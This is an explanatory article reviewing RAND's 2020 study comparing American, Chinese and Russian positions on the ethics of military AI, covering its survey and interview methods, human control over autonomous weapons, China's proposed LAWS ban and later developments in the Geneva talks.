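# RAND's 2020 study comparing American, Chinese and Russian ethics of military AI

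## What the study asked and how it was done

Military artificial intelligence is armed forces' use of computer systems for work that normally takes human intelligence. Much of this work is routine, such as sorting drone footage, translating documents and planning the movement of supplies. Some systems pick out targets, and a few can attack them. By the late 2010s, the United States, China and Russia were all developing military AI, while governments, engineers and campaigners argued over whether a machine should ever kill a person without human approval. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) compared what the three countries said about the ethics of these systems with what they were building, and advised the US Air Force on how to respond.

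The seven authors worked for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation based in California. Their client was the Director of Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Resources at Air Force headquarters, who commissioned the work through Project AIR FORCE, the division of RAND that carries out studies for that service with federal money. They set out to answer five questions:

1. Which military uses of AI exist now or will probably appear in the next 10 to 15 years, and with what benefits and risks?
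2. What legal, moral or ethical issues do they raise, and how much do Americans care about them?
3. What are China and Russia building, and do their leaders want norms or treaties that would limit it?
4. Does any of the three countries have "vulnerabilities due to ethical or cultural limits" that an opponent could exploit?
5. What should the Air Force do to get the benefits while reducing the risks?

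The Air Force commissioned the study out of concern that the United States might go into its next war at a disadvantage if American leaders held back on military AI on ethical grounds and their rivals did not. The question is reasonable for an air force to ask, but it is slanted in treating scruples as a possible weakness and assuming that the Air Force will build these systems. It is also hard to answer, because it requires knowing what foreign governments sincerely believe as well as what they are buying. Morgan and colleagues reported finding no specific weakness of this kind in any of the three countries.

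### Research from 2018 with a 2020 date

The research ran from October 2017 to September 2018. The team shared its work with the Air Force on 27 September 2018 and delivered the report in October. The report was approved for public distribution in March 2020, about 17 months later. Morgan and colleagues warned that the text "does not capture the current state of the topic" at publication, since new organisations and important policy steps had appeared in the meantime. They acknowledged that expert and public opinion might have changed too.

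Citing the study as "RAND 2020" leaves out that warning. The text describes a United Nations meeting in August 2018 as the most recent one, and at least two of the interviews date from March 2018. A few footnotes cite later material, including a December 2018 article on nuclear stability and a July 2019 military manual. Someone must have kept updating the references after delivery, which makes the evidence look more recent than it is.

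By then RAND had moved on to a broader assessment, which *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* summarises. Congress had asked for it in the defence act for 2019, as had the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon office for speeding AI into service. Atherton (2019), in *The Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI*, was already discussing RAND's work on the Pentagon's readiness for AI in December 2019, three months before the older study was cleared. The publication dates therefore put the two pieces of research in the wrong order. A finding such as "ethics is a low priority in Russia" is best read as a judgement about Moscow in mid-2018.

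### The method, step by step

The team began by reviewing the literature on AI and its history, and made a first assessment of the legal and ethical risks against the rules of war. It then interviewed 29 experts, 24 in structured interviews of up to an hour and five in informal conversations as they became available. The 24 included 17 people with expertise in AI, five with expertise in China and four with expertise in Russia (two counted under both AI and China). The 29 included academics, business people, former Pentagon officials and retired generals.

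Each structured interview opened with broad questions about benefits, risks and ethics, then turned to short hypothetical scenarios drawn from ten the team had written. One scenario involved a missile that searches for enemy radars. Normally a human approves each target, but if the missile loses contact with the pilots, it attacks any radar that switches on in its area. The interviewers asked what the risks were, then asked again with the target next to homes and schools.

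The interviews were a sensible way to draw out expert thinking, but they measured it only loosely. The experts chose their own definitions of AI, and their time horizons ranged from the present to 30 years ahead. Many ran out of time before hearing every question. Morgan and colleagues concluded that the answers varied too much for advanced statistical analysis.

While the interviews went on, the team reviewed Chinese and Russian publications, English-language assessments of both countries' programmes, and position papers governments had submitted to the United Nations. It also wrote a survey for the American public and ran it on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where people do short online tasks for small fees. The survey had 26 questions about military AI and nine about the respondent. Respondents took about ten minutes to complete it and earned 71 cents each.

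The summary gives the sample as about 2,500 people, but the technical appendix reports 2,047 responses. The team removed the fastest tenth, the slowest tenth and those that looked careless, leaving 1,586. The published percentages are based on these 1,586 responses, so that is the figure to use. The respondents were not a random sample of Americans. Fifty-three percent had a four-year degree, compared with 30 percent of the population, and Democrats were overrepresented.

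RAND polled the public for two reasons. Leaders in a democracy need to know what citizens will accept, and public opinion may also matter legally under the Martens Clause, a passage in the rules of war that dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people under "the dictates of public conscience", and campaigners have argued that public hostility to autonomous weapons therefore counts against their legality.

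Finally, the team checked its statements about foreign programmes against classified sources, but published nothing from those sources. The check reduces the risk of factual errors, such as reporting that Russia has a robot it does not have. It helps outside readers less, because they cannot tell which sentences it changed or whether the classified material was relevant to what Chinese and Russian leaders think about ethics.

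Only people in the United States could take the survey. The study therefore draws on official policies, interviews and a poll for the American side, but on official papers, military journals, press reports and the opinions of about a dozen specialists for China and Russia. An honest poll on weapons policy would have been difficult to run in either country, but without one the study has direct evidence of public feeling from only one of the three countries whose "cultural limits" it asked about.

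### Human control and the button on the Aegis console

A lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS, is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human authorising each attack. States disagree on the exact definition, and the study's doubts about China's proposed ban are based largely on that disagreement.

The usual way to describe human control comes from John Boyd, an Air Force colonel who in the 1980s described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and tries to complete the loop faster than the enemy. With a human *in the loop*, a weapon may find targets and prepare to attack them by itself, but it fires only when an operator approves. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon completes the whole sequence alone while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene.

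The same weapon can often be run in any of these three ways. Morgan and colleagues illustrate this with Aegis, which American warships have used since 1983 to defend themselves against missiles and aircraft. Its crew can switch among several settings by pushing a button. Under two of them, "Semi-Auto" and "Auto SM", a human has to approve each engagement. Under a third, "Auto-Special", which is meant for attacks too heavy for the crew to manage, the system engages by itself and the operator supervises.

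A treaty requiring a human in the loop would be hard to verify. An inspector could board a ship, count the missiles and examine the radar, and still not know which setting the crew would choose in a fight. The study compares this with chemical weapons, where proof of use is contentious even though there is physical evidence to collect. After a fight, a software setting may leave hardly any. Beijing has no better means of confirming that a US destroyer keeps humans in the loop than Washington has of confirming the same about a Chinese ship.

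The Aegis example is limited because the button moves the human from in the loop to on the loop, not out of it. The step to full autonomy rests on a separate argument that a supervised weapon and a fully autonomous one often differ only in procedure, and that even this difference disappears when events move too fast for the supervisor to react. According to a footnote, a switch that is technically easy can still be unsafe if nobody designed the controls for it. Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee a good decision. In 1988, a human operator on the USS Vincennes fired the Aegis missiles that shot down an Iranian airliner.

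The study's wording shows how unclear the categories are. It describes LAWS as weapons that attack with no human in control of the engagement, but then advises that a human should approve each use of lethal force by any LAWS the Air Force develops. Under a strict reading, a weapon operated that way would not be a LAWS. The advice makes sense only if the term covers any weapon capable of attacking alone, whatever its current setting, and a good deal of existing equipment might then qualify.

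The idea of a human in the loop also doesn't account for software that only gives advice. An analysis program might flag a building as an enemy hideout, an officer might pass the finding up, and a commander might order a strike without knowing that a machine made the first selection. Formally, there would still be a human in the loop. Morgan and colleagues think such software can be as dangerous as AI that moves and shoots, and it gets much less attention.

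### The law and the forum

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs fighting. Three of its principles matter most here. *Distinction* requires a force to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. *Precaution* requires active steps to spare civilians.

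Critics such as Human Rights Watch argue that no machine can meet these duties, because a machine cannot read the body language that separates a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy, and because weighing lives against a military objective requires moral judgement, not calculation. Defenders answer that this depends on where the weapon is used, since such judgements rarely arise when it is hunting submarines in the open ocean. The Pentagon's law of war manual says the duties bind people, not weapons, so people must refrain from using an autonomous weapon when they expect excessive harm. Some lawyers think this effectively rules out full autonomy, since a person has to make the judgement for each attack. RAND did not try to settle the matter.

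States have discussed these questions mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has been in force since 1983 and works through add-on protocols that each restrict one type of weapon, such as landmines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The study also used CCW papers as evidence, because China and Russia had to state positions there in writing that they seldom explained elsewhere. The researchers found those papers "sometimes cryptic and vague".

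### Three classes of risk

Morgan and colleagues sorted the dangers of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic risks.

*Ethical* risks include breaches of the law of armed conflict, offences against human dignity, and threats to privacy and other human rights. The clearest example is the difficulty of holding anyone accountable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The commander did not pick the target, the programmer did not foresee the situation, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

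*Operational* risks arise when systems fail or when an enemy hacks or fools them. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing two crew members. The study attributes the shootdown to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output despite one's own doubts.

*Strategic* risks concern war and peace between states, such as a lower threshold for using force, the spread of weapons to terrorists, and the loss of nuclear stability. One example is a "flash war", in which two sides' autonomous systems react to each other faster than diplomats could step in, much as interacting trading programs drove down the American stock market within minutes in 2010.

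The study excluded the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, in which machines surpassing human abilities could turn on humanity as a whole. This was partly because the researchers thought such a system unlikely within their horizon of 10 to 15 years, which runs to somewhere between 2028 and 2033. The study does include loss of control over more ordinary systems, among the operational risks.

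The authors later use this sorting to argue that Beijing and Moscow genuinely care about operational and strategic risks, since no leader wants weapons that misfire or crises that escalate out of control. They doubt that either government cares as much about the ethical risks. But they admit that the classes overlap. A missile that mistakes a bus for a rocket launcher has malfunctioned, and it has also failed to distinguish civilians from combatants. A general who buys better sensors because he hates wasting missiles will also spare the passengers, so such cases don't show whether a government has humanitarian motives. Only cases where self-interest and humanity favor different choices can show that, such as a weapon that works as intended and kills without anyone's approval.

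## Why the study doubted China's call for a ban

In April 2018, delegates from 84 countries attended a meeting of the CCW's expert group in Geneva, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), an account from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which lobbies for a treaty against autonomous weapons. On 13 April the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a short protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous weapon systems". The United States and Russia both rejected the idea of a ban.

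Morgan and colleagues doubted that China's call for a ban meant much, for four reasons. China defined a LAWS so narrowly that a ban would cover almost no weapon in existence or on order. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was developing military AI as fast as it could. China had also adopted a humanitarian cause before to narrow it: after 2009 it stopped opposing the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states may intervene when a government massacres its own people, and began promoting a version that suited it. Finally, no company, scholar or campaign group in China could hold the government to anything stricter.

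RAND's researchers found it difficult to tell whether China feared killer robots or wanted to look like a supporter of arms control while making it ineffective, and they stopped short of calling China insincere. Most of the case for doubt rests on how China defined the weapons it wanted to ban.

### Five characteristics, all at once

A few days before the announcement, China had circulated a position paper listing five "basic characteristics" of LAWS:

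1. *Lethality*: the device carries enough payload to kill.
2. *Autonomy*: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. *Impossibility of termination*: once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
4. *Indiscriminate effect*: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. *Evolution*: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

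Morgan and colleagues took these five characteristics as joint requirements, so a weapon must have all five to count as a LAWS. The grammar favours this reading, because the characteristics are features of a LAWS, not kinds of LAWS, and a weapon that lacks one doesn't fit the description. But China's wording, that LAWS "should include but not be limited to" the five, could also be read as an open list of warning signs, any one of which might bring a weapon under the ban. On the study's reading, "not limited to" makes the definition even narrower, because any feature added later would be another condition to meet. China (2022) settled the point in a later working paper, which proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "with all of the five characteristics".

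Two types of weapon show how much China's proposed ban would leave out. The first is Aegis in Auto-Special, its supervised automatic setting. The second is a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles an area until it finds a target and dives into it. Suppose this one hunts for radar signals and nobody can recall it after launch.

| Characteristic | Aegis in Auto-Special | Radar-hunting munition |
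|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| No human control throughout | No, an operator supervises | Yes, if the task begins at launch |
| Nobody can stop it | No, the operator can | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No, it engages incoming missiles and aircraft | Probably not, it attacks only radars |
| Learns beyond expectations | No | No |

Morgan and colleagues excluded Aegis because its crew can stop it, and the munition because it doesn't learn. They did not address the requirement of indiscriminate effect, perhaps because a munition that cannot detect a school beside the radar does, in a sense, kill regardless of conditions. Yet this requirement is probably the main reason the ban would add little, since the law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. With the other requirements added, the ban covers only weapons that generals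 are unlikely to want: machines that kill anyone they meet, cannot be switched off and change in ways their owners didn't foresee.

Even the requirement of lethality would leave some military systems outside the ban. Sky Eye, a Chinese drone helicopter that the study describes, finds a target, marks it with a laser, checks whether it has been destroyed and moves on to the next. It carries no weapon, so it would not count as a LAWS, although an armed aircraft or a gun battery could fire at whatever it marks.

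### A ban on use only

China's delegation "stressed that [the ban] is limited to use only", according to the campaign's notes of the meeting. Countries could therefore go on developing, testing and stockpiling the weapons. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology, quoted the notes four days later in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). She also noticed that the Chinese air force had published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement. Morgan and colleagues quoted the words "the use of" in their chapter on China but did not comment on them.

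China's call to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development isn't necessarily a trick. China said its model was the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer such lasers but not to make them. That model suits autonomous weapons less well, because a laser built to blind is a distinct object, while autonomy may be just one of a weapon's settings. An army could train with the weapon for years and switch on its autonomy only when a war began.

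China had also wavered over whether it wanted a treaty. In a December 2016 paper, it supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS and dismissed phrases such as "meaningful human control" as too vague to base law on. Its April 2018 paper left out that support, but days later its delegation called for a ban. Kania suspected that China was being vague deliberately. She pointed out that a 2011 entry in the PLA's own dictionary defined an AI weapon far more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. A ban based on that definition would have covered many weapons.

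### Weapons and money

The researchers surveyed what China was building to judge whether its call for a ban was sincere. They found stealth drones such as Sharp Sword, which may have to act alone where an enemy jams their radio links, and plans for the D3000, a 30-metre robot warship that would stay at sea for up to 90 days. Chinese warships already had close-in defensive guns that could probably fire by themselves. The PLA was also funding research on drone swarms and on software to distinguish warships from civilian vessels. But the researchers knew of no fully autonomous Chinese weapon in service or in development. A software change could make several existing systems fully autonomous, though the researchers acknowledged that this was equally true of American equipment.

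A government can want armed drones with considerable autonomy and still not want ones that nobody can stop, so China's pursuit of autonomy in its drones is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. The survey shows that China was keeping its options open, which its definition of the weapons to be banned would have allowed.

The study relied on a poor source for its figures on Chinese spending. It quoted Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson, who estimated that China spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. The study compared these figures with the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon spent on all emerging technologies in 2017. Jamieson ran intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance at the headquarters of the Air Force, which had commissioned the study.

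Acharya and Arnold (2019) examined the figures in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They noted that Jamieson had not published a method or said that the money was for research, or even that it was public. The sum is therefore not comparable with a Pentagon budget. For their own estimate, they took the Chinese finance ministry's 2018 research figures, used grant descriptions and funding calls to work out the share that went to AI, and assumed a similar share for the military's undisclosed research. The total came to a few billion dollars a year, including at most about $2.7 billion for defence. They had little confidence in the exact numbers but thought tens of billions highly unlikely.

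The correction lowers the total but does not show that the PLA was behind. A later analysis from the same centre, reported in the South China Morning Post, drew on more than 18,300 PLA contracts and found that the Chinese military could be spending at least as much on AI as the American military.

### The party's fear of disobedient machines

The study also gives a reason why Beijing might have been sincere in calling for a ban. The Communist Party keeps the PLA under constant political supervision and allows its officers little freedom, so its commanders may be slow to trust autonomous weapons. For the same reason, Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons in battle. But Morgan and colleagues thought the generals would ask whether a machine or an indoctrinated soldier was more likely to carry out orders, and some might prefer the machine.

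As proof that computers can defy the Communist Party, the study reports that two Chinese chatbots held an "autonomous discussion" in August 2017, decided that they did not love the party, and were quickly shut down by the authorities. News reports from the time contradict most of this account. According to Reuters' *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (2017), the bots were answering questions from users of QQ, a messaging service, and did not talk to each other. One of them, BabyQ, replied "no" when someone asked whether it loved the party. The other, Microsoft's XiaoBing, said that its dream was to go to America.

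Tencent, which runs QQ, took both chatbots offline and declined to say why. Officials may have pressured it, and Liu, in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, treated the shutdown as censorship, but pressuring the company is different from "authorities" shutting the bots down. The evidence for what the bots had written was also thin. The BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017) traced it to posts that users had shared. The idea of a private conversation may have come from another story that summer, about Facebook chatbots that developed their own language, which Reuters mentioned in the same article.

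The party has reason to worry about software that produces forbidden sentences. But a chatbot that repeats an opinion from its training data hasn't judged the party and rejected it, and the episode is very weak evidence of how the PLA would treat an armed drone.

### Would China keep to a ban?

China's record on treaties is mixed. Morgan and colleagues accused China of signing human rights treaties that it never intended to follow and of neglecting its obligations to the World Trade Organization, but they found that it had shown more restraint on weapons.

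China joined the treaty against biological weapons in 1984. The US State Department reported signs of an active offensive programme in 2002 and 2006, but by 2010 it objected only to some research that could serve peaceful or military purposes and to China's silence about a programme in the 1980s. China joined the chemical weapons treaty in 1997 and seems to have no active programme, although the US government punished Chinese companies in the early 2000s for selling chemical equipment to Iran. Poor supervision may explain those sales just as well as Chinese government policy does.

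The closest parallel is the protocol on blinding lasers, which China had named as its model for a ban. After signing it, China stopped producing the ZM-87, a laser that could blind people permanently, which was more than the protocol required. Chinese firms have since made laser rifles that reportedly blind people only temporarily. They have also built a prototype, the ZKZM-500, that is meant to burn skin and equipment but might also destroy eyesight. American aircraft also came under Chinese laser attack near Djibouti and over the East China Sea. Morgan and colleagues judged that all this probably complied with the letter of the protocol, if not its spirit. They added that outsiders can't easily judge compliance, because a laser that is legal at long range might blind someone permanently at close range. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging whether software complied with a LAWS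 ban.

By contrast, China openly produces landmines and cluster munitions and, like the United States, has refused to sign the treaties that ban them. The researchers found some hope in this because China had not tried to take credit for a ban while secretly breaking it. They concluded that China shows more restraint where it has signed a treaty than where it has not.

That pattern is real, but it doesn't prove that treaties restrain China. Governments tend to give up only the weapons they can do without. China may have given up blinding lasers because it signed the protocol, or it may have signed because it had little use for them. According to the study, nobody can know what China would have done otherwise, though Chinese lasers and germ weapons would probably be more dangerous without the treaties. The landmine case also bears on the 2018 offer, because a government so willing to refuse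 a treaty in public probably supports one only when it would give up little by doing so.

The study's evidence on legal checks is thinner. China has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Morgan and colleagues wrote that China had no review programme "to speak of", relying mainly on a 2010 article by a scholar in the PLA Navy's court system. It is still hard to tell from outside whether China reviews weapons in secret or hardly at all. According to *Compliance by Design III* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the American military academy at West Point, China publishes no detailed review procedure, although its National Defense Law commits it to observing its treaties.

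### Companies and scholars

The researchers also did not expect anyone inside China to enforce a promise. Du Yanyong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote about the ethics of military robots in 2014, but such work was rare until July 2017, when a government plan called for ethical norms and laws on AI. Tencent then published a book arguing that autonomous weapons must distinguish combatants from civilians. Zhou Jian, the founder of a technology company, and other executives called for a ban soon after Elon Musk and other AI figures did so in an open letter. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote that AI, not the working class, might be the "gravedigger" that capitalism had prepared for humanity.

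State and party newspapers covered the open letter fairly warmly, and a government-affiliated journal published Zhao. Morgan and colleagues partly attributed this to state influence, since the views in circulation tended to match those of China's diplomats in Geneva. At international talks on AI standards in Beijing in April 2018, a government institute rather than an industry body led the Chinese delegation. China had nothing like the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the researchers found it difficult to imagine a large Chinese AI firm refusing a military contract if the government pressed it to accept. Public anger had led to some privacy rules, but these bound companies and left wide exceptions for national security.

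All this makes it likely that the PLA will do whatever the party decides, but it isn't evidence of what the party wants. Scholars may echo the diplomats because the state steers them or because they share the same worry.

### The advice to support China's proposal

Despite these doubts, Morgan and colleagues thought that supporting China's proposal might be in America's interest. The ban would not affect any current or planned American weapon, so it was unlikely to be a plot to hold back American AI. It would place at least some obligations on China, and Washington could then press for stricter ones and impose political costs if the PLA broke its commitments. China had also complained in its 2018 paper that national weapons reviews varied too much to be trusted. The researchers wanted to use that complaint to push China to adopt reviews like those that American weapons already undergo.

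A ban that covers no weapons would not require China to change anything. The benefits depend on improving the definition during the talks, and China could refuse to do so. Kania warned that banning such an extreme class of weapon could implicitly legitimise every weapon outside it, including fully autonomous weapons with an off switch. The chapter doesn't discuss this risk.

The drafting advice also contains a slip. The study suggests that American negotiators "narrow the definition of LAWS somewhat" by removing the requirement that the weapon learns and expands its abilities, but this would widen the definition, because more weapons would then meet it. The researchers presumably meant to tighten the *ban*, since they wanted to bring it closer to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The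 change would still achieve little by itself, because the radar-hunting munition would remain outside the ban as long as the definition required a weapon to kill indiscriminately. Negotiators would have to remove that requirement too, and China would then be agreeing to a quite different ban.

### China's position since 2018

The five characteristics have not changed in substance, but in 2018 China used them to define LAWS as a whole. In its working paper of July 2022, China used them to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should ban, and left the definition of LAWS open. It said "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they are always under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the law of armed conflict.

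Some weapons fall into neither class. A munition that nobody can recall is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it is unacceptable only if it also kills indiscriminately and learns. On a strict reading, China has set a higher standard for acceptable weapons than the RAND researchers saw in 2018, but it proposes to outlaw only the very worst. China also wants each country to choose its own measures for the acceptable class. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier complaint about national reviews, and it removes much of the leverage that the study hoped to gain from that complaint.

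Chinese officials give several reasons for the scope of the ban they propose. In 2018 they argued that LAWS might fail to tell soldiers from civilians and might make war cheaper and so more frequent. The 2022 paper adds that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and interfere with peaceful uses of the same technology, and that a wider discussion would cause more disagreement and make a result less likely. Other military powers make similar arguments for a narrow treaty.

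Kania, though she doubted China's motives, thought that its part in the Geneva talks should be welcomed. She cited research by Iain Johnston showing that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrain it. This agrees with the study's findings on lasers and biological weapons. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the interaction between people and machines.

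China has become more cautious about timing. It supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", as a 2024 statement put it, meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako found that the five cumulative requirements had not changed through the 2025 talks, and he called the stance comfortable and low in risk. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, told a UN committee in October 2026 that weapons "must remain under human control". He also called for "differentiated regulation", which fits the two classes of 2022.

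A month later the CCW's review conference closed without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributed the failure to those two countries, so China never had to show whether it would have accepted a treaty.

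## American and Russian positions, and the comparison of the three

In the RAND study, Morgan and colleagues portrayed the United States and Russia, the two governments that Løvold blamed for the result in Geneva, very differently. They described American policy on autonomous weapons as "one of restraint" and suggested that Moscow might see ethics as "a luxury it cannot afford". Yet in 2018 both governments opposed a treaty and argued that the law of armed conflict already covered these weapons.

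### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The claim of American restraint rests largely on the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or get instructions from a human. Morgan and colleagues called the directive the world's most advanced public policy on autonomous weapons.

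The American directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend ships and bases can go through normal procurement. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review when the military need is urgent. The policy could therefore allow a weapon that finds and kills people by itself if the right officials approved it.

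The directive also does not specify how much human judgement is "appropriate". American diplomats in Geneva preferred this wording to "meaningful human control", which they considered too subjective, but RAND's researchers found the American wording "somewhat nebulous" too. The diplomats explained that judgement could enter at any stage of a weapon's development and use, not only at the moment of attack. On that view, an officer who launches a missile to look for its own target may already have exercised enough judgement. At the August 2018 meeting, the American delegation also argued that autonomy could help weapons do what commanders intended, so a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Morgan and colleagues reported this argument without endorsing it.

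RAND's researchers also quoted senior American officials. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, promised in 2016 that the Pentagon would use autonomy "only to empower humans". A year later General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the American military, said he thought it unreasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". These statements are good evidence of what the leadership thought at the time, but they did not bind later officials.

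### Why the United States held back

Morgan and colleagues thought accidents had made American commanders wary. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar, because its crew believed an Iraqi missile was coming. The nearby USS Jarrett had its Phalanx, a rapid-firing defensive gun, in an automatic mode. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds, injuring nobody. In a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on a Japanese ship shot down an American plane instead of the target it was towing, though the crew ejected safely. In 2003, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy jet and the crew of the British Tornado.

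This is plausible, but the researchers offered it only as a likely explanation and didn't name anyone who had cancelled a weapon because of these accidents. Phalanx and Patriot both stayed in service despite the accidents, evidently because ships and bases need protection from missiles.

The chapter's conclusion adds a moral explanation, that offensive weapons have "a higher moral bar to clear" because attackers can call off an attack that endangers civilians, while defenders may have no such choice. Morgan and colleagues wrote that American leaders had "as a result" not used autonomous combat aircraft or the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for and attack a ship on its own.

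Earlier in the same chapter, the study gives different reasons. The Navy withdrew the Tomahawk because it feared the missile would hit the wrong ships. That fear is partly moral, since those ships might be carrying civilians. But the Navy cancelled the best-known autonomous aircraft, the X-47B, because of its cost and lack of stealth. The experimental drone had landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refuelled in the air in 2015. Work on an AI planner, meant to cut the time needed to rewrite the American nuclear war plan from 18 months to three days, ended because the Soviet Union collapsed.

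The Pentagon was meanwhile developing the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which its maker advertised as able to select and attack targets without GPS or contact with its operators. RAND's researchers thought it might sometimes have to operate with full autonomy. If a moral objection had kept autonomous weapons out of offensive operations, it should have applied to this missile.

There is better evidence that the Pentagon cared about safety. Its research agency, DARPA, was funding work to check that learning systems stay safe as they adapt, and to develop software that can explain its decisions to an operator. But this work mostly addresses what Morgan and colleagues classed as operational risk, which they believed Beijing and Moscow cared about too. The chapter shows that the United States had been slow to field autonomous offensive weapons, but not how much of that was due to ethical concern.

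### Russia's paper and its interpreters

Russia explained its position in a paper for the Geneva expert group dated 4 April 2018. It asked other governments not to define LAWS in a way that would hinder research or start an argument about "good" and "bad" weapons. It noted that AI could make weapons more precise and so spare civilians. Russia accepted the need for a "due level of human control", but wanted each state to choose the "forms and methods of such control". Morgan and colleagues took the paper to mean that an algorithm might count as human control because humans had written it. That reading would permit most, if not all, of the autonomous systems then in use or development.

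Russia also pointed to national weapons reviews, which Additional Protocol I requires. Andrei Grebenschikov of the Russian foreign ministry said Russia "strictly adheres" to this requirement and urged countries outside the protocol, such as the United States, to join. The researchers replied that the United States had its own reviews and was far more open about them. Their answer is fair, though no international body checks either country's reviews.

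The view that Moscow cared little about ethics comes mostly from interviews. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at CNA, an American research organisation, said that Russia "is not looking at [AI] as an ethics issue". He thought such a debate would be premature because Russian forces had so little autonomous technology. Russia had not yet fielded an armed drone comparable to the Predator, which the United States had used in combat since 2001. Bendett also believed that Moscow wanted to reduce civilian harm mainly to improve its image abroad. Kiril Avramov of the University of Texas said that worries about AI like those of Elon Musk and Google were absent from Russian public life.

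Only five of the 29 experts specialised in Russia. They may well have been right about what Russians did not discuss, but they were observing from the United States, where it is easy to miss a Russian discussion. The chapter quotes Igor Popov, a retired Russian colonel who considered in a military journal whether a machine should have the right to kill, and complained that the defence ministry told the public nothing about such questions. Morgan and colleagues also cited two articles on combat robots from *Security Index*, a Russian journal. One had the phrase "A Machine with License to Kill" in its title, and the other listed Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among its contributors. The researchers used these articles for other facts and did not discuss them as signs of a debate. The three articles suggest that there was some debate in Russia, though not much.

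The chapter also predicts that in a war, Russia's concerns about autonomy "would likely vanish" if Moscow believed its survival was at stake. It describes a government so nervous of NATO that it sees threats everywhere, and argues that countries accept more risk and more autonomy as they feel more threatened. The evidence for this link was an interview with Avramov and RAND's own survey of Americans, who were more willing to accept autonomous weapons when American troops were losing. Since the survey was of Americans, the argument should apply at least as well to the United States. The researchers themselves wanted American forces to be able to match an enemy that used fully autonomous weapons.

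The researchers also found reasons to expect Russian caution. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the system had malfunctioned and did not pass on the alarm. In the same period the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model called RYAN to compare Soviet and American strength. If the Soviet figure fell below 40 percent of the American one, the KGB and the generals were to recommend a nuclear first strike. The researchers thought such close calls might have taught Russian officers to distrust machines, and that a high command used to central control would hesitate to let subordinate units use autonomous weapons.

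Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, can wait near a coastal city until it receives a signal to attack. A human decides when it strikes, but underwater communication is so poor that nobody can reliably call it back.

### Three countries, three kinds of evidence

In their summary, Morgan and colleagues wrote that China and Russia "do not appear to have the same ethical concerns as the United States". They followed this immediately with "Therefore" and advice to keep developing military AI. The last chapter is milder. It says that both countries had acknowledged ethical concerns, but that Russia gave them low priority and China had defined LAWS too narrowly for a ban to affect its weapons.

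The researchers judged each country on different evidence. They assessed the United States mainly by its policies and the history of its programmes, China by the weapons it was building and the treaties it had kept or broken, and Russia by a diplomatic paper and the impressions of specialists. The contrast weakens when a test used on one country is applied to another. Morgan and colleagues distrusted China's proposed ban because it would stop no weapon that China was developing, but they did not name an American weapon that Directive 3000.09 had stopped. They also thought Russia's vague language left it room to change its mind later, but the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the United States similar room.

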